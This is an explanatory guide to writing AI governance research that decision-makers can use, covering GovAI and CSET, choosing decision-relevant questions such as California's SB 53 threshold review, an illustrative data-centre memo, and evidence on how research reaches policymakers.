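# Writing AI governance research that officials and AI companies can use

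## What the advice says and why it is given

AI governance is the work of deciding how governments, companies and other institutions should handle the development and use of artificial intelligence. Researchers ask, for example, which AI models a law should cover, how a company should test a model before release, and which chip exports a government should restrict. The people who decide these questions mostly do not do the research. They work in legislatures, ministries and agencies, or at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the research comes from think tanks, nonprofits and universities.

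Experienced researchers often advise newcomers to start from a decision that somebody has to make and to deliver the answer in a short, clear document. Starting from a decision means doing decision-relevant research, whose answer could change what an identifiable person or body decides. The decision-maker may be a legislator, an executive, or a staff member who prepares the choice for one of them. The short document is usually a policy memo, which answers one question for a named reader in one to a few pages and usually recommends an action.

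### Two organisations that write for decision-makers

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Yale University in 2016 with Allan Dafoe as its founding director. It became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018, then left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. It now calls itself a think tank, and its stated aim is to help decision-makers in government and industry through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its staff publish research, write bespoke analysis for officials and companies, and run fellowships that train people for jobs in the field.

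The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 and is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its stated mission is to give decision-makers data-driven analysis of what emerging technologies mean for security. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda combines questions that policymakers and other leaders bring to staff with topics where staff think more data would help.

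### The advice in its clearest versions

The most explicit written version is *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* by Akash Wasil (2024), who was supervising research fellows at the ERA AI Fellowship in Cambridge that year. He describes a failure he considers among the most common, in which someone finds an important topic, works on it for several months, writes 20 to 50 pages, and then discovers that nobody in particular can act on them. He advises researchers to name, before starting, the people the work should affect, down to specific individuals if possible, and to prefer projects where they have some way of reaching those people. It helps to talk to a few of them early, since a researcher's guess about what an agency needs may be wrong.

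Wasil also thinks that many researchers wrongly assume they have to write a paper of 20 pages or more. A memo, draft legislation, a short explainer or a tool that officials can use may work better. Whatever the format, officials are unlikely to find it on their own, so the researcher has to email the relevant people or reach them through someone who already knows them. One reader who replied to the post thought it reasonable to spend half of a project's time talking to people.

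The post has more caveats than the short version of the advice suggests. Wasil accepts that a project can be worth doing because it builds the researcher's own expertise, and that some work with no audience today may have an important one later. He also says that the product need not be legible (clear to a busy reader without specialist training), because a few months spent getting less confused about a topic can be a good use of time. Together, these large exceptions would permit a fair amount of research that no official is currently asking for.

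Helen Toner gave the best-known version of this advice from an institution in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers. Toner, then CSET's interim executive director and now its executive director, said that CSET sits inside a university but its people are "not academics". It has no tenure-track staff and organises its work around what will be useful to policymakers and other decision-makers, not around academic journals. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said that staff had done more than publish from the beginning. They also seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them, and work with their teams on legislation.

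These statements carry different kinds of authority. Wasil states that the post gives personal opinions, which ERA may not share. Toner was speaking as the head of CSET, and CSET's job advertisement *Frontier AI Research Lead* similarly asks for someone who can turn technical findings into clear, policy-relevant insights, write for non-experts and brief policymakers. The advertisement describes one job at CSET, though, and doesn't claim that everyone in AI governance should work this way. Neither organisation appears to have published a full guide for outside researchers. The nearest thing may be a *Nature* opinion piece by Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, which CSET announced in *How Scientists Can Inform Policy Decisions* (2022). Murdick based the piece on personal experience.

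The slogan "memos instead of papers" describes GovAI rather poorly. GovAI's *Research Fellow* job page lists academic publications alongside policy memos, reports and blog posts, and offers fellows a lot of freedom to choose among them. GovAI also advertises its articles in *Science* and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It does require applicants to submit a research proposal with a well-reasoned path to impact. Even CSET keeps some contact with academic venues. Its researchers presented work at two scientific AI gatherings in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Both organisations want their research to inform somebody's decision, but they agree less on the form it should take.

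### Four reasons

The advice is based mostly on the situation of the people who receive the research. They have little time, and many of them are not specialists. Louis Coiffait, a British civil servant who answers researchers' questions in Emerald Publishing's *Tips on how to write for policy makers*, describes officials as usually educated non-specialists. Such readers can follow a good argument, but a subfield's vocabulary slows them down, and they may never reach an answer on page 30. *Using the “executive summary” style*, a guide from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, therefore recommends putting the key points first for policymakers and executives who may lack both the context and the time to acquire it.

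Brevity solves only part of this problem. Kathryn Oliver and Paul Cairney, who study how evidence enters policy, explain the rest through bounded rationality, the idea that people with more information than they can process use shortcuts. *The dos and don'ts of influencing policy* (Oliver and Cairney, 2019) describes how policymakers rely on trusted experts and scientific sources, and also on beliefs, emotions, habit and whatever is familiar. An official may therefore give more weight to a phone call from someone they know than to a two-page memo from a stranger. Some officials are also specialists who need more than a brief summary. Toner pointed out to ChinaTalk that the US government employs millions of people, including subject-matter experts who want details and evidence. A memo with no supporting analysis would be too thin for them.

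Another reason is timing. A policy window is a short period in which officials are ready to act on an issue and look for worked-out options. Wasil expects at least one more large shift in how seriously governments take AI risk, and thinks there may be critical periods of only a few weeks or months in which policymakers try to work out what to do. A researcher who starts from nothing when such a period begins will probably finish after it ends. An academic paper can easily take a year or more from first idea to publication, including peer review, in which other specialists check the paper before a journal or conference accepts it. By then, officials may have made their decision or moved on to another issue.

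This mismatch is at least as good a reason to start research early as it is to write short documents, which is the lesson people often draw from it. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy and strategy research* uses CSET as an example. In 2019 AI policy was a niche subject that most policymakers were not thinking about, but CSET's researchers were already working on export controls, data protection and cybersecurity. When AI sped up and the government needed expertise, that slow research allowed them to give quick answers, and they went on to testify to Congress. A team that had written only two-page memos on current questions would have had much less to offer.

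Windows are also hard to plan around. Oliver and Cairney summarise policy studies as describing long periods of little change, occasionally interrupted by an opportunity for major change. A crisis can shift attention from one issue to another, but this is rare, and a policy can stay the same for decades. Researchers who build alliances and learn how the system works may see results only after years, or never. Wasil's "weeks or months" is one experienced person's forecast about AI, not a measured pattern.

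The third consideration is that governments are short of people who understand AI. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what AI systems can do now and how they are affecting the world. He thinks the most fundamental difficulty is that key institutions, especially government bodies, are short of expertise and staff. If an agency has nobody who can judge a technical result, publishing the result is not enough, and outsiders have to explain what it means and how far to trust it. There seems to be demand for this help. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, from government bodies and from AI companies writing their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which risks a company will not accept and what it does to avoid them.

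Finally, a general finding is usually not enough to settle a decision. If a company finds that a new model is good at biology questions that matter for weapons, the test score does not settle whether a government should require safeguards. In a report that GovAI summarises, GovAI researcher Luca Righetti tried to close part of the gap between test results and decisions by estimating the harm AI could cause. He assumed that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which equals about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or damage of roughly $100 billion.

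An official can compare a figure like that, unlike a test score, with the cost of a safeguard. Righetti acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and reached similar median estimates, but with wide uncertainty. An official also can't tell from the figure which safeguard to choose or who should enforce it.

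GovAI took up this last gap in 2022, when it set up a policy team. Markus Anderljung, who led the team, wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI labs should do in the next few years. Among other things, the team planned to start from a desirable outcome and reason back to concrete recommendations. Toner described a more modest version of this work to ChinaTalk. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET's staff asked how officials would put the controls into effect and whether they had the information to do it. Such questions rarely come up if a study concludes only that some form of control would be desirable.

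### Older than AI governance

Very little of this advice began with AI. Byman (2024) notes in *Writing Policy Recommendations for Academic Journals* that the field of international security already has many works on the gap between academics and policymakers, plus workshops and government funding programmes meant to narrow it. He adds that some journals profess an interest in policymaking but do little about it, while others ignore it.

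Oliver and Cairney collected advice of this kind across many disciplines. They searched academic databases, selected journals and websites in the summer of 2018 and kept 86 publications that told academics or policymakers how to deal with each other better. The oldest dated from 1971, and 34 had appeared in the previous two years. Most were blogs, letters and editorials, many of them opinion pieces by people who had moved between research and government. The authors found the advice very consistent over time and between fields as far apart as gerontology and ecology, and they boiled it down to eight recommendations:

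1. Do high-quality research.
2. Make it relevant and readable.
3. Learn how policymaking works.
4. Be accessible to policymakers, and engage with them routinely, flexibly and humbly.
5. Decide whether to be an "issue advocate", who argues for a course of action, or an "honest broker", who sets out the evidence and leaves the choice to others.
6. Build relationships with policymakers, and agree on ground rules.
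7. Be entrepreneurial, or find someone who is.
8. Keep asking whether to engage at all, and whether it is working.

Wasil's post would fit easily into this list, mostly under the second, fourth and seventh items. AI governance adds a second group of readers, inside companies, and a greater sense of urgency.

Oliver and Cairney argue that the advice they collected sounds like common sense because it is bland and generic, and that the people giving it disagree about what it means in practice. Some tell academics to make simple, definitive statements, while others tell them to convey complexity. Some think anyone on a public salary has a duty to influence policy, while others fear that researchers who try will lose the independence that makes people listen to them.

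AI governance researchers also disagree about whether to advocate for policies. CSET states that it does not, although its publications may include a researcher's assessment of which actions would help security. Announcing GovAI's new policy team, Anderljung said it would spend some of its time advocating for recommendations but leave most of that work to others. A newcomer told only to "be useful to policymakers" won't know which approach to take, and one who ends a memo with a recommendation has already partly chosen advocacy.

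The evidence for the advice is also thin. Many of the 86 pieces assume that their tips work without showing it, and they often cite one another and sometimes repeat the same phrasing, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Oliver and Cairney particularly doubt that researchers need only supply content in a better format for others to use. They write that this approach is safe, but that nobody has shown it changes policy. This counts more against people who think the advice is mainly about memos than against Wasil, who insists that researchers work to reach people.

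A later review found somewhat firmer ground, though not much of it. Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson (2020), in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, screened 5,225 titles and abstracts on American social policy and found only 27 studies that had systematically examined how research reaches policymakers. Those studies favour starting early, working through champions and brokers, and making research timely, relevant and accessible, which is close to what people in AI governance recommend. But 18 of the 27 used only qualitative methods, mostly interviews, and the authors call rigorous quantitative evaluation rare. (A few experiments on policy briefs do exist.)

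Oliver and Cairney observe that the advice comes mostly from people who consider themselves successful at influencing policy. It probably works best for others like them, who are confident in policy settings and already have access and credibility there. "Email the relevant people" is easier to follow for a fellow at a well-known Washington think tank than for a doctoral student who knows nobody in government. Wasil suggests that people without a network start with their programme's research managers and mentors, but this only helps those already in a programme.

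## Choosing a question that someone has to decide

Junior researchers often start with a topic such as "compute governance", the use of computing power to regulate AI. Wasil gives this example in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* and thinks it is a good start but not yet a project. Someone who proposes to work out what to do about open-source risks can spend months on high-level ideas and finish nothing.

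To turn a topic into a project, the researcher identifies a specific decision, who will make it, when, and what powers they have, and then asks which finding would change it. If an official would do the same thing whatever the research found, the question may be interesting, but it isn't relevant to the decision.

### From "compute governance" to a question

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, provides a convenient example of such a decision. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update this definition. The department can only recommend, because changing the definition takes a new law.

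A usable question might be which dangerous models fall below 10²⁶ operations and whether a different threshold would catch them. The department can leave the definition alone if there are hardly any such models, but it has a reason to propose a change if there are several. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) pointed to possible examples from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

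The department's powers and deadline narrow the question further. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. A threshold based on a hacking test would fit that requirement badly, because nobody has the scores until the model exists. The department must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a new federal law could make the project pointless. A researcher who starts in December 2026 will miss the first recommendation but has a year before the second.

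Finding out such things early takes little work. Wasil writes a one- or two-page outline of his motivation and current thinking, and sends it to about ten people who might raise objections or introduce him to others. He tells them what feedback he wants, such as whether the direction is worthwhile or whether one argument holds. He wants to avoid working for months before somebody mentions a consideration that would have changed the project at the start. Researchers who find senior people intimidating can begin with people they find less intimidating and ask them whom to approach next.

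Wasil's ten readers are people in his network, who may know the subject well but not the decision. For the California question, at least one reader should be someone who helps prepare the department's recommendation. A commenter on the post suggests consulting such people at the start to learn their constraints, halfway through to refine the ideas, and at the end to get the research used.

### Chipmaking equipment

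One of CSET's first projects, in 2019, looked at what progress in AI depends on, including talent, data and computing power. For computing power, its researchers focused on the machines that make chips rather than the chips themselves. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the reasoning was that a government should ask what the buyer will do instead before it cuts off a supply. For example, refusing to sell a country light bulbs achieves nothing, because it can buy them anywhere.

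By contrast, only one company, in the Netherlands, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the software for designing chips comes mainly from American firms. Toner calls such products chokepoints, by which she means that they have very few suppliers and that a newcomer could not easily replace those suppliers. She argues that controlling these products slows China's efforts to build its own supply chain and keeps it dependent on American chips.

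This was a good question partly because the evidence could have led to the opposite answer. If CSET had found a dozen suppliers around the world, the same reasoning would have counted against controls.

The United States has since restricted both equipment and advanced chips, and Toner is much more confident about the equipment controls. For the chip controls, she sees more trade-offs and no agreement on the goal. Officials first justified them by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, though much military equipment uses smaller chips than those in data centres. Later the goal was to stop China from building very advanced AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a larger market share for American chips, which would be a reason to sell more of them. A researcher can't say whether a control works until its goal is settled, so the outline should state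 the goal as well as the decision.

Toner also doubts that the government has implemented the equipment controls particularly well. Attention and resources moved to chips, and her colleagues question why officials have granted so many export licences. She said she would need to check the details. Her account suggests that someone had to decide who would review the licences, as well as whether to control the equipment.

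Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner, described CSET as one of several groups whose data and suggestions culminated in the controls. Toner did not dispute this, and said that the government had gone on to control what CSET identified. But Toner heads CSET and Wiblin was a friendly interviewer, and their accounts don't establish what officials would have done without CSET's research. Toner also mentions that the first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, in ZTE's case before CSET opened. CSET may have helped officials pick a better target for a policy they were already inclined to pursue.

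### A long report with a reader waiting

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on advanced AI. He then asked three senior figures, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help the state develop workable safeguards. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) ran to more than 50 pages. It set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill.

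Three weeks after the final version of the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener, whose earlier bill had been vetoed, rewrote his new one, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the bill would now make large companies publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and credited the report for the new provisions. The bill already contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, so those can't be credited to the report.

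The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 followed some recommendations more closely than others:

| Recommendation in the report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers' safety and security practices public | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Disclose testing before release | The same developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model |
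| Disclose data sources and how people use the models | No such duty (a 2024 California law partly covers training data) |
| Have third parties assess risks | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not commission an audit |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
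| Keep thresholds adaptable | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year |

The evidence of influence is better here than for many policy reports, because the law's opening findings name the working group and repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the matching sentence in the law leaves out third-party evaluations. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that legislators also dropped a requirement for third-party audits before the bill passed.

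Other people shaped the law too. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that it became weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) reproduces the most detailed comparison of the report with the bill. That comparison came from a group that co-sponsored the bill and had an interest in showing a close fit, and some of its matches describe an earlier draft. The vetoed bill had already included safety protocols, audits and incident reporting, according to *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum), so these ideas did not originate with the working group. The working group's main contribution may have been a milder version that both Newsom and Wiener could accept.

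Toner told ChinaTalk that the change from one year to the next was "a crazy turnaround". She had reviewed a draft of the report, as had GovAI's Markus Anderljung, so she wasn't a complete outsider. The three leaders of the working group were more restrained and said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

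"Verify" remained the weaker half of the motto. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A year later Newsom signed two more laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes criteria for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029.

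SB 53 also created new decisions, which raised new research questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which Ziosi wrote with a group led by Singer that included two GovAI researchers, is for the people who have to implement such laws. The group asked which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a company's framework should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. These questions are much narrower than the one Newsom asked in 2024, and the people answering them have less freedom to choose the subject.

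### Questions that AI companies face

A company's safety framework is a promise about its own conduct, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the company keeps it. Researchers at GovAI therefore asked how an independent party could check whether a company follows its framework, a process they call a third-party compliance review. A company considering such a review has to decide who will conduct it, what the reviewers may see and how much of the result to publish.

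SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a state official may also need to know how to check compliance. GovAI, which advises both officials and AI companies, hosted a closed event in Paris in 2025 on the role of third parties. Its researchers planned further work for 2026 on auditing and on how companies can comply with the new rules in California, New York and the EU.

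Some companies have since given outsiders much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers its agreements for METR and three other organisations to work as assessors inside the company. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

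These arrangements settle some of the same practical matters as a compliance review, such as access and publication. But an embedded assessor isn't necessarily checking compliance with a framework. Nor is GovAI's having published first evidence that it persuaded either company, because outside scrutiny had many other advocates, including the California working group.

### Decisions that nobody faces yet

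Researchers who start from a decision tend to choose one that already has a date. A researcher who follows the procedure strictly will study California's 2027 threshold review and may never get to a problem that no agency has noticed. Wasil allows for much of this by making exceptions for work aimed at future audiences and work that builds expertise. He also passes on a senior researcher's advice to think in terms of multi-year programmes, because sustained engagement with a topic is itself one of the main products of research.

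CSET's early start on export controls supports the objection. Toner told ChinaTalk that when CSET's founders proposed a whole organisation to work on emerging technology and national security, people asked whether they meant one with about four staff.

The California report also depended on existing work. For evidence on what companies disclose, its writers relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers. On average, the developers scored 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduce those risks. The writers had less than six months between Newsom's request and their first public draft, so they could hardly have built such an index themselves.

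Researchers can also specify a future decision. They can name an event that would force the decision, such as a serious attack carried out with AI, and then ask which body would have to respond, what powers it has and what it would need to know. They can't test the outline on the official who will face that event, but people who handled a comparable crisis could still find mistakes in it. Research on incident reporting or compliance reviews also helps with today's models, and it would matter more if later models were more dangerous.

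This reply has limits, because researchers can claim a future audience for almost any paper, and some useful exploration has no decision attached, even broadly defined. Wasil would allow such work if researchers choose it deliberately, which seems reasonable for someone with a few months to spare. That advice is less helpful to an organisation deciding how much of its budget to spend on exploration.

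The case for early work is stronger if AI advances very quickly. California took almost exactly a year to go from veto to signed law. Toner warned that if AI automated its own research and made ten years of progress in six months, a government would have no time to form a commission, read its report and debate it in the next session. She did not think this was the most likely outcome.

### Who supplies the question

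A question from a decision-maker limits what the research covers. The California report left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres, and it says openly that its focus was based on an understanding of what Newsom had asked for. A report on everything would have been less useful. Even so, a governor's request determined which harms a group of leading academics studied, and the law based on their report has the same gaps.

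Funders can narrow the agenda before anyone writes an outline. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, told Toner that he had spent years trying to convince funders that competition with China mattered for AI. He thinks they found the idea "too spicy" and that CSET exists only because they trusted its founding director, Jason Matheny. This is one person's theory, and he had an interest in the outcome. But if he is right, the question about chipmaking equipment nearly went unasked for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

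Researchers who study companies raise a different worry, that they will avoid questions that could make them lose access or a future job. GovAI counts positions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its alumni's successes. Toner's experience on OpenAI's board illustrates this pressure. She told 80,000 Hours that after the board tried to remove the company's chief executive, she thought she could speak more freely than others because her professional roots were outside the West Coast. Many people in and around the company depended on their reputation in that one community.

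None of this shows that GovAI has softened its findings. In 2025 its researchers raised concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a comparable model, and that criticism can't have been entirely welcome. The main funders GovAI names for that year are philanthropic organisations, not AI companies. However, its annual report doesn't explain how it handles conflicts of interest when it advises companies. Staying nonpartisan and out of advocacy gives CSET a partial safeguard. Toner sat on GovAI's board while running CSET, so the two organisations are less separate than they look.

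Disclosure helps readers judge such ties. Ziosi and colleagues list contributors who changed jobs after finishing their part of *Trust but Verify*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the California report, is now at Anthropic. An adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI, and one of the writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports. The moves don't discredit the work, but readers may want to know about them when reading the group's discussion of how strictly the state should treat AI companies.

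Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking whether a company pays for an outside evaluation and whether it can limit what the evaluators disclose. The same questions suit research that a company or an agency has requested. A researcher can agree at the start to publish whatever they find, and can name in the paper who requested the work. They can also show the outline to someone who would be harmed by a bad decision, such as a worker or a patient, because an official or a company may never think to ask that person's question.

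## Writing the memo and getting it read

A researcher who began with a decision already has the memo's first line, the question the reader has to settle. The answer comes next, followed by the two or three facts that support it. The author then states how confident they are and what is missing, lists the options with their drawbacks, and recommends an action, naming the person or body with the authority to take it.

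### A memo on data centres

Large American cloud companies were increasingly looking at data centre sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2025, but it wasn't clear that building there was any cheaper than in the United States. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a December 2025 report by GovAI researcher Amelia Michael, compares the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each country and estimates that the totals are similar.

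Suppose an adviser to the US commerce secretary has to comment on a proposal to subsidise American data centres so that companies don't leave for cheaper sites in the UAE. The proposal and the memo are both invented for this reference, and neither the memo nor its recommendation comes from GovAI.

> **To:** Adviser to the Secretary of Commerce
>
> **Question:** Should the department back a subsidy to match the UAE's data centre costs?
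>
> The department should not back the subsidy on present evidence. GovAI estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre costs about as much in total in the UAE as in the United States. Energy is cheaper here, but construction costs more and permits cause delays.
>
> The estimate is provisional. Public data are sparse, and the UAE had no site that large when GovAI published in December 2025. The model also leaves out differences in grid connection times, which could change the answer.
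>
> The department has three options:
>
> - Backing the subsidy would be expensive, and the cost gap it targets may not exist.
> - Speeding up permits would be cheaper, but other agencies and the states control many of them.
> - Waiting for connection data would take time, and companies may commit to building abroad meanwhile.
>
> I recommend advising the Secretary not to back the subsidy, which Congress would have to fund, and asking the Department of Energy for connection times.

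The memo is about the subsidy rather than costs in general because the adviser has to comment on the subsidy. This requires an inference that goes beyond Michael's report. If total costs are similar, there is little gap for a subsidy meant to close a cost gap to address. Researchers often leave that inference to the reader, who may not have time to make it.

The answer comes before the description of the model, so an adviser who reads only the first sentence still knows what the author thinks. The author writes "not on present evidence" because a flat "no" would be too strong a claim.

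The answer relies on the similar totals and the cheaper American energy. The second fact is worth including because many readers will assume the opposite (GovAI itself calls it perhaps counterintuitive), and a reader surprised by one number may start to doubt the others.

The adviser learns from the paragraph on confidence what could reverse the conclusion. The paragraph identifies the specific information that is missing, and the recommendation includes a request for it. "More research is needed" would apply to nearly any report and give the adviser nothing specific to request.

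The memo gives a downside for each option, including waiting. These are rough judgements, and a real author would want figures for at least the first two. The memo recommends only what its reader can do. An adviser can brief the secretary and ask another department for data, but can't cancel a subsidy or connect a power line. An author who prefers to be an honest broker could present the options without recommending one.

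### What the short version leaves out

The memo omits most of Michael's possible explanations for the companies' interest: subsidies, expected falls in cost, business opportunities that come with investing, and hedging against American delays. An adviser who learns only that cost is not the reason will probably ask what the reason is. The memo also omits every individual cost behind the totals, and it doesn't mention that the United States has a more hospitable natural environment and a strong domestic industry.

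Anyone who wants to check the estimate or build on it needs those details, and a 150-word memo has no room for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, started from Michael's cost model when it estimated the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre. It scaled the site up from 100 megawatts to one gigawatt, assumed newer servers and updated some of the prices, which brought the yearly cost down from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt.

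The half-sentence on grid connections would have been the most dangerous thing to cut. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concluded that how quickly a data centre gets power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. So connection delays, which Michael's model leaves out partly for lack of data, may well outweigh the differences it includes.

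The Carnegie Endowment ranks both countries at the top for competitiveness, largely because big projects move fastest there, so the UAE doesn't necessarily have the edge. But cutting the caveat to save a dozen words would have given the adviser a much more confident answer than the evidence supports.

The usual solution is to write both a full report and a memo that links to it. The adviser reads the memo, and a specialist in the department can check the model in the report. People who advise researchers to "write memos" often don't mention that writing both takes more work than writing either one.

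### Bills, explainers and tools

Draft legislative text suits a legislator who already wants to act and needs something to introduce. It can be as short as a memo, and writing it exposes gaps that a paper can leave open. A paper can propose that "the government" should monitor large clusters of AI chips, but a bill has to specify which office will do it, what counts as large, what the office may demand from owners and what happens if they refuse. The obvious office may be the wrong one. NIST, the US standards agency, has plenty of expertise on AI but is not a regulator, so enforcing safety rules would be an unfamiliar job for it.

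Researchers don't have to draft perfect legal text, since Congress has its own lawyers who put bills into final form, but they need to know the lobbying rules. American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying, although nonpartisan research may support a position if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly. A very short document may not meet that condition by itself, which is another reason to back it with a longer report.

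An explainer answers a more basic question, such as how a data centre connects to the grid or what an AI company means by a safety framework, and usually makes no recommendations. It is most useful before a policy window opens, when officials expect a series of decisions on a subject but don't yet know which ones. A tool lets readers work out their own answer. For example, Epoch AI published its cost model as a spreadsheet, so an official who distrusts an assumption can change it and see how the estimate changes.

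### Reaching the reader

In *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, Wasil repeats a slogan he had heard, that doing the research is step one and getting people to pay attention to it is step two. The slogan ends, "Don't skip step two." Many people in the field used to skip it. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* reports that, of the people in AI governance its writer asked, the vast majority had never talked to a congressional staffer.

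That writer had been helping the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, answer a US agency's request for comments on AI accountability. Public consultations like this are probably the easiest way for someone who knows nobody in government to reach officials, because the agency has already published the question, the deadline and the address. A written comment can easily be overlooked among the others, but it gives its author a reason to ask for a meeting.

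In a direct email, it makes sense to put the question and answer in the body and ask for a short conversation. In a briefing, the researcher can give the answer in a few minutes and leave most of the time for questions. These often show what the memo missed, such as a legal limit on the agency's powers or a colleague who has to agree.

Wasil was advising summer fellows who had about eight weeks, so the commenter's suggestion of spending half the project talking would mean a month of conversations. A researcher who already knows the relevant officials could manage with less, and one who is still learning the subject may have little to tell them after a month.

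Organisations can offer roundtables and secondments as well as individual meetings. In 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a closed roundtable for 10 to 15 experts on Britain's position in AI. It followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. GovAI also seconded staff to the British government's technology department and to the OECD, where they could see what officials ask for. GovAI lists the cost of building American data centres among the subjects it took up with US policymakers that year. Michael's report came out only on 22 December, so some of those conversations probably took place before there was a report to send.

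If the memo is about a bill, the researcher's work continues after the first meeting. A researcher who briefed a senator's staff on the audits once planned for SB 53 and then moved on couldn't have helped the staff judge the later decision to drop the audits. Following up means reading each new version of the bill, telling staff what an amendment would do, and answering their questions within a day or two. This is also where research is hardest to tell from advocacy, and people in the field disagree about who should do it.

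### Clicks, cosponsors and tax letters

Few experiments have tested this kind of outreach, and they measure very different things. In one about AI, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance research lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They sent six versions of the email at random. Some told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, some gave neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each of these three types had one version about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

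The researchers then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well. Legislatures with more resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

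These are relative increases. For illustration, if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean 67. The result is a reason to open a memo with a real case if there is a good one, because stories seem to get at least as much attention as facts. It is very little evidence about persuasion, because a click only means that somebody in the office was curious, and that person may not have been the legislator.

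Adam Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a legislative decision in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), a field experiment in an American state legislature. He randomly selected legislators for briefings on pending bills, and those selected were more likely to cosponsor the bills. Cosponsoring is a public commitment, but it takes little effort, and many cosponsored bills never pass.

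The strongest evidence of a change in actual policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016, and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to an optional session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained the research for 30 minutes, without jargon or regression tables, and showed an example letter. After 15 minutes of questions, the mayors received a printed policy brief with the same content.

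Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the control municipalities used reminders, and attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the plausible range is roughly zero to 21 points. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended, and the average effect across all invited mayors is about 4 points.

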